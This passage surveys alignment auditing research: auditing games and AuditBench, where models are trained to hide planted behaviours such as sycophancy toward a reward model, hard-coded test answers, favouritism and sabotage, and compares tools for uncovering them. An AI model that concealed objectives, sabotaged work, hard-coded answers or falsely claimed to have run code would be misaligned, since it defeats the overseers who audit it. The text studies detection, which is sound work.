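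Usefulness is also a poor substitute for uniqueness when someone needs the explanation itself. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems, and Mahale points out that two competent analysts could file contradictory accounts of the same system. Repairing the system would not show which account was right.

When choosing a repair, an overseer can at least compare rival explanations to decide what to test. Testing the input (2, 0) is enough to choose between the two repairs in the table, and one swap between questions revealed the mistake about capitals. An overseer who stops at the first explanation that works doesn't know which inputs to try, so it is worth looking for a second one before changing the model.

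## How often auditors find a planted behaviour

An overseer can look for the cause of a behaviour only after someone has noticed it, and some behaviours appear so rarely that ordinary testing misses them. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors find such behaviours. One team trains a behaviour into a model, an auditor who doesn't know what it is investigates the model, and the team scores the auditor's report against the known answer. *LACUNA* planted facts in known weights so that answers could be scored in the same way, but in an auditing game the auditor has to identify the behaviour rather than the weights responsible for it. Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

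Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to seek approval from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams of people investigated, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams could use several techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder was one that worked. One model and four teams are too few to show how often auditors succeed in general.

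### AuditBench

People who have learned which behaviour was planted cannot repeat the same audit, so researchers also use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test by planting 14 behaviours across 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary answers. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some versions give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and others present hard-coded answers to impossible programming problems as complete solutions.

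For each behaviour the researchers trained four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of concealing it:

- Demonstrations or documents. Half the models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way.
- Mild or strict concealment. Many models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. For mild concealment, they used examples of answers without an admission. For strict concealment, they also used admissions as examples of what to avoid.

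The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model being audited and in most runs had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten possible behaviours, and the run succeeded if another model judged any of the ten to be right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

Three of the tools change what the agent can feed into the model. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of an answer. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. The agent had either a single-input version of each tool or a batch version, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs.

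| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, one input at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that acts out risky scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

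Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Investigations using batched text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with mild concealment and 82.6% with strict concealment. The tool's overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of about 31% on demonstration-trained models. Across all the tools, the average was 51.3% for document-trained models with mild concealment and 22.2% for demonstration-trained models with strict concealment. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points in the latter group.

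Five of the tools used the model's activations: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into the tokens they favour. On document-trained models with mild concealment, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made little difference on demonstration-trained models with mild concealment and lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with strict concealment. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

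These rates are not the chance that a real audit would succeed. The agent had ten guesses, and an overseer would have to check each one. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the test does not measure false alarms. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with mild concealment, which may have made the tools look better on that group.

### Useful evidence that did not help the agent

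Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether their output contained strong evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion one input at a time, the agent never used the tool. When it could prefill answers, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The batch tools avoided this problem because the agent no longer had to think of good inputs.

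Other tools distracted the agent from better ideas. When it had Petri's transcripts to read, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue suggestions from Petri, such as self-preservation. Most of Petri's standard scenarios involve high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resemble. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

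The agent also overlooked good evidence. On a model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. An auditor in a game has to come up with the right hypothesis without a description of the behaviour, so this is a much larger part of its work than it was for the models in Karvonen and colleagues' study, which had a description when they guessed causes.

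The sparse autoencoder did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. On the document-trained model with mild concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and 15 with text completion in batches. This model was also one of the 12 the researchers had used to refine the tools.

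### Why internal tools did better in other audits

Internal tools came out well ahead of prompting in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). The researchers took 33 models with narrow extra training, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and compared each with the original model it came from. They ran both on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, subtracted the original's activations on the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. In symbols, the average difference at token j is

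δ_j = average of (h_j after training − h_j before training)

where h_j holds the middle layer's activations. Although the web text had nothing to do with the extra training, δ_j often revealed its subject. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the tokens closest to δ_j included "Culinary". Steering the model with δ_j made it write text resembling its training data. An agent based on GPT-5 that received these results did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only prompt the models. It did over 30 times better on specific details.

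AuditBench's internal tools had no original model for comparison. Subtracting the original's activations removes most of what the two models have in common, which isolates the effect of the extra training. AuditBench also applied its sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens to activations from the same 50 general prompts for every model. Those activations might have shown no sign of a behaviour that appears only in a particular context. With the batch tools, by contrast, the agent could give a hint about which inputs to try.

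AuditBench also compared the internal tools with stronger black-box methods. Text completion in batches can produce text like a model's training documents, which probably explains why it did so well on document-trained models. User sampling worked in a similar way on the models that favour Anthropic researchers. When asked to write users' messages, these models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with mild concealment. None of the internal tools helped with that behaviour. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, but neither compared activation differences with batches of generated inputs.

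### Audits with a person in charge

People may notice evidence that an agent misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and left the other two benign. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

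The auditor classified all five models correctly, which tossing a coin for each would achieve one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each benign one. Petri's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour, hid that evidence. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

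The test was easy in one important respect, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. But it was unusually hard in another, because even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. If the benign models had misbehaved less, Petri's scores alone would have been enough to identify the saboteurs. The trial also had only one auditor, so it cannot show how well other people would do.

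Evidence in the transcripts decided this game, so the game does not show whether tools that explain a model's activations help people. The 2025 game is better evidence because some of its auditors used sparse autoencoder features, but they also had other techniques, so it is hard to tell how much the features contributed. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar groups of people with and without the tool, as AuditBench does with agents.

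### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

An auditor who can train the model has another option, which is to see how readily it learns a suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already has a behaviour should need less training to show it everywhere. Their procedure is:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
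2. Fine-tune the model on them for about 100 steps with LoRA, but let only a random fraction p of the LoRA weights change.
3. Score how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. Repeat with all the LoRA weights free to change, and divide the first score by the second.
5. Do the same with a control, either a model believed not to have the behaviour or a behaviour the model is believed not to have.

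The result of step 4 is

R = e(M_p) / e(M_1)

where e is the score and M_p is the model after training with the fraction p. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 when 5% of the weights can change and 80 when all of them can, while a control scores 16 and 80. R is 0.75 for the model and 0.2 for the control, which suggests that the model already had the behaviour. The fraction matters, because with too few weights neither model learns anything, and with too many both learn equally well.

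The researchers first tried this on five versions of Qwen3-8B with hidden behaviours, such as failing to mention obvious risks, and five controls. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two groups, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them for every behaviour. The researchers also trained each of the five models on examples of all five behaviours. With 5% of the weights, four of the models almost fully learned their own behaviour but not the other four behaviours. All five models had difficulty learning to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already had that hidden behaviour, so ease of learning also depends on the behaviour.

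Kane and colleagues used AuditBench to test models they had not made themselves. They screened 13 demonstration-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, all with strict concealment, against two preregistered criteria. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than 50% of responses to prompts meant to trigger it. The 95% interval for its excess over ordinary Qwen3-14B also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. The six that failed included those trained to flatter, to defer to users and to promote themselves.

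The method distinguished all seven models with planted behaviours from ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the LoRA weights were free to change. The training examples were related to the planted behaviours but didn't match them exactly. For the model whose planted behaviour was scepticism of AI laws, the examples were answers that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. An auditor may therefore not need to guess the behaviour exactly.

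Seven out of seven has a 95% interval of 65% to 100%, and the result applies only to behaviours that are strong and distinctive once triggered. The control, ordinary Qwen3-14B, lacks all of the extra training, not just the planted behaviour, so some of the difference may come from other effects of that training. A stricter test would compare each model with AuditBench models that have other planted behaviours.

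Kane and colleagues then tested two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma-3-27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of the LoRA weights brought this out about as strongly as training all of them, which was not true of two control models. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Other researchers had found this behaviour with a large search over prompts. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for lashing out or recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. But safety training probably makes those two harder to learn than a false claim about code, which could explain part of the gap.

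The study does not report rates of missed behaviours or false alarms, and it does not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also must suspect a behaviour before they can write examples of it, and the method does not reveal when the behaviour occurs.

### What each kind of access adds

The tests differ too much in their models and scoring for an exact comparison, but they give a rough idea of what further access is worth:

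| What the auditor can use | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 56 in AuditBench | 35.5% of investigations succeeded |
| Full control over the format of the input | The same 56 | Up to 58.0% succeeded |
| The model's activations | The same 56 | No overall gain over ordinary chat |
| Activations of the model and of its original | 33 with narrow training | Over twice the score of prompting alone |
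| Further training | 7 that passed a filter | All 7 distinguished from the original |

The difference between the first two rows matters for outside auditors because the three best tools in AuditBench need inputs that the ordinary chat setting doesn't allow. Sheshadri and colleagues describe that setting as similar to what most commercial interfaces offer. A company could allow the extra inputs without revealing any weights or activations.

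The last two rows depend on having another model for comparison. A developer usually keeps earlier versions of a model, but an outside auditor may receive only the finished one. Even a developer may have no suitable earlier version if the behaviour emerged gradually over a long training run.

Auditors with more access to a system's outputs can still miss a planted behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box tests can miss a behaviour tied to a narrow condition unless the auditor already knows a good deal about what to look for.

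### Traces of narrow training

An auditor's score on planted behaviours is informative about real audits only if natural behaviours are about as easy to find. The activation differences give reason to doubt this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes them to training data in which every example has the same subject, which makes the model favour that subject even where it is irrelevant. Removing the average difference from the activations made the models worse at predicting their training data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated data into the training data mostly removed the traces, but in some cases it also made the planted behaviour harder to learn.

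Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to plant a behaviour affects how easily an auditor can find it. They trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods and three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily an auditor could find it should then come mostly from the training method.

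With an activation oracle, an investigator identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% for models that had acquired the behaviour through altered examples in a normal stage of their training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. It was 16.3% for new models that the researchers trained on the answers of the existing ones. They suggest that the behaviour was harder to identify in these models because they had learned from ordinary-looking answers instead of unnatural training texts.

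Adding unrelated data hid the traces less reliably than the earlier study had indicated. Across eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it clearly lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of the training methods also varied between behaviours and between the two base models. An auditor therefore cannot correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from a score. All of these models are very small, and larger ones might give different rates, but AuditBench shows a similar dependence on training at 70 billion parameters.

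These results do not show how hard natural behaviours are to find, because researchers do not know which training method most closely resembles the way those behaviours arise. Internal tools did not help an agent predict natural behaviours, so their success on planted ones may overstate their value. It is also unclear whether the batch tools would keep their lead on natural behaviours, since they did best on models trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour. The tests of limited-parameter fine-tuning on Gemma and Qwen avoid this difficulty, but they cover only one known behaviour in each model.
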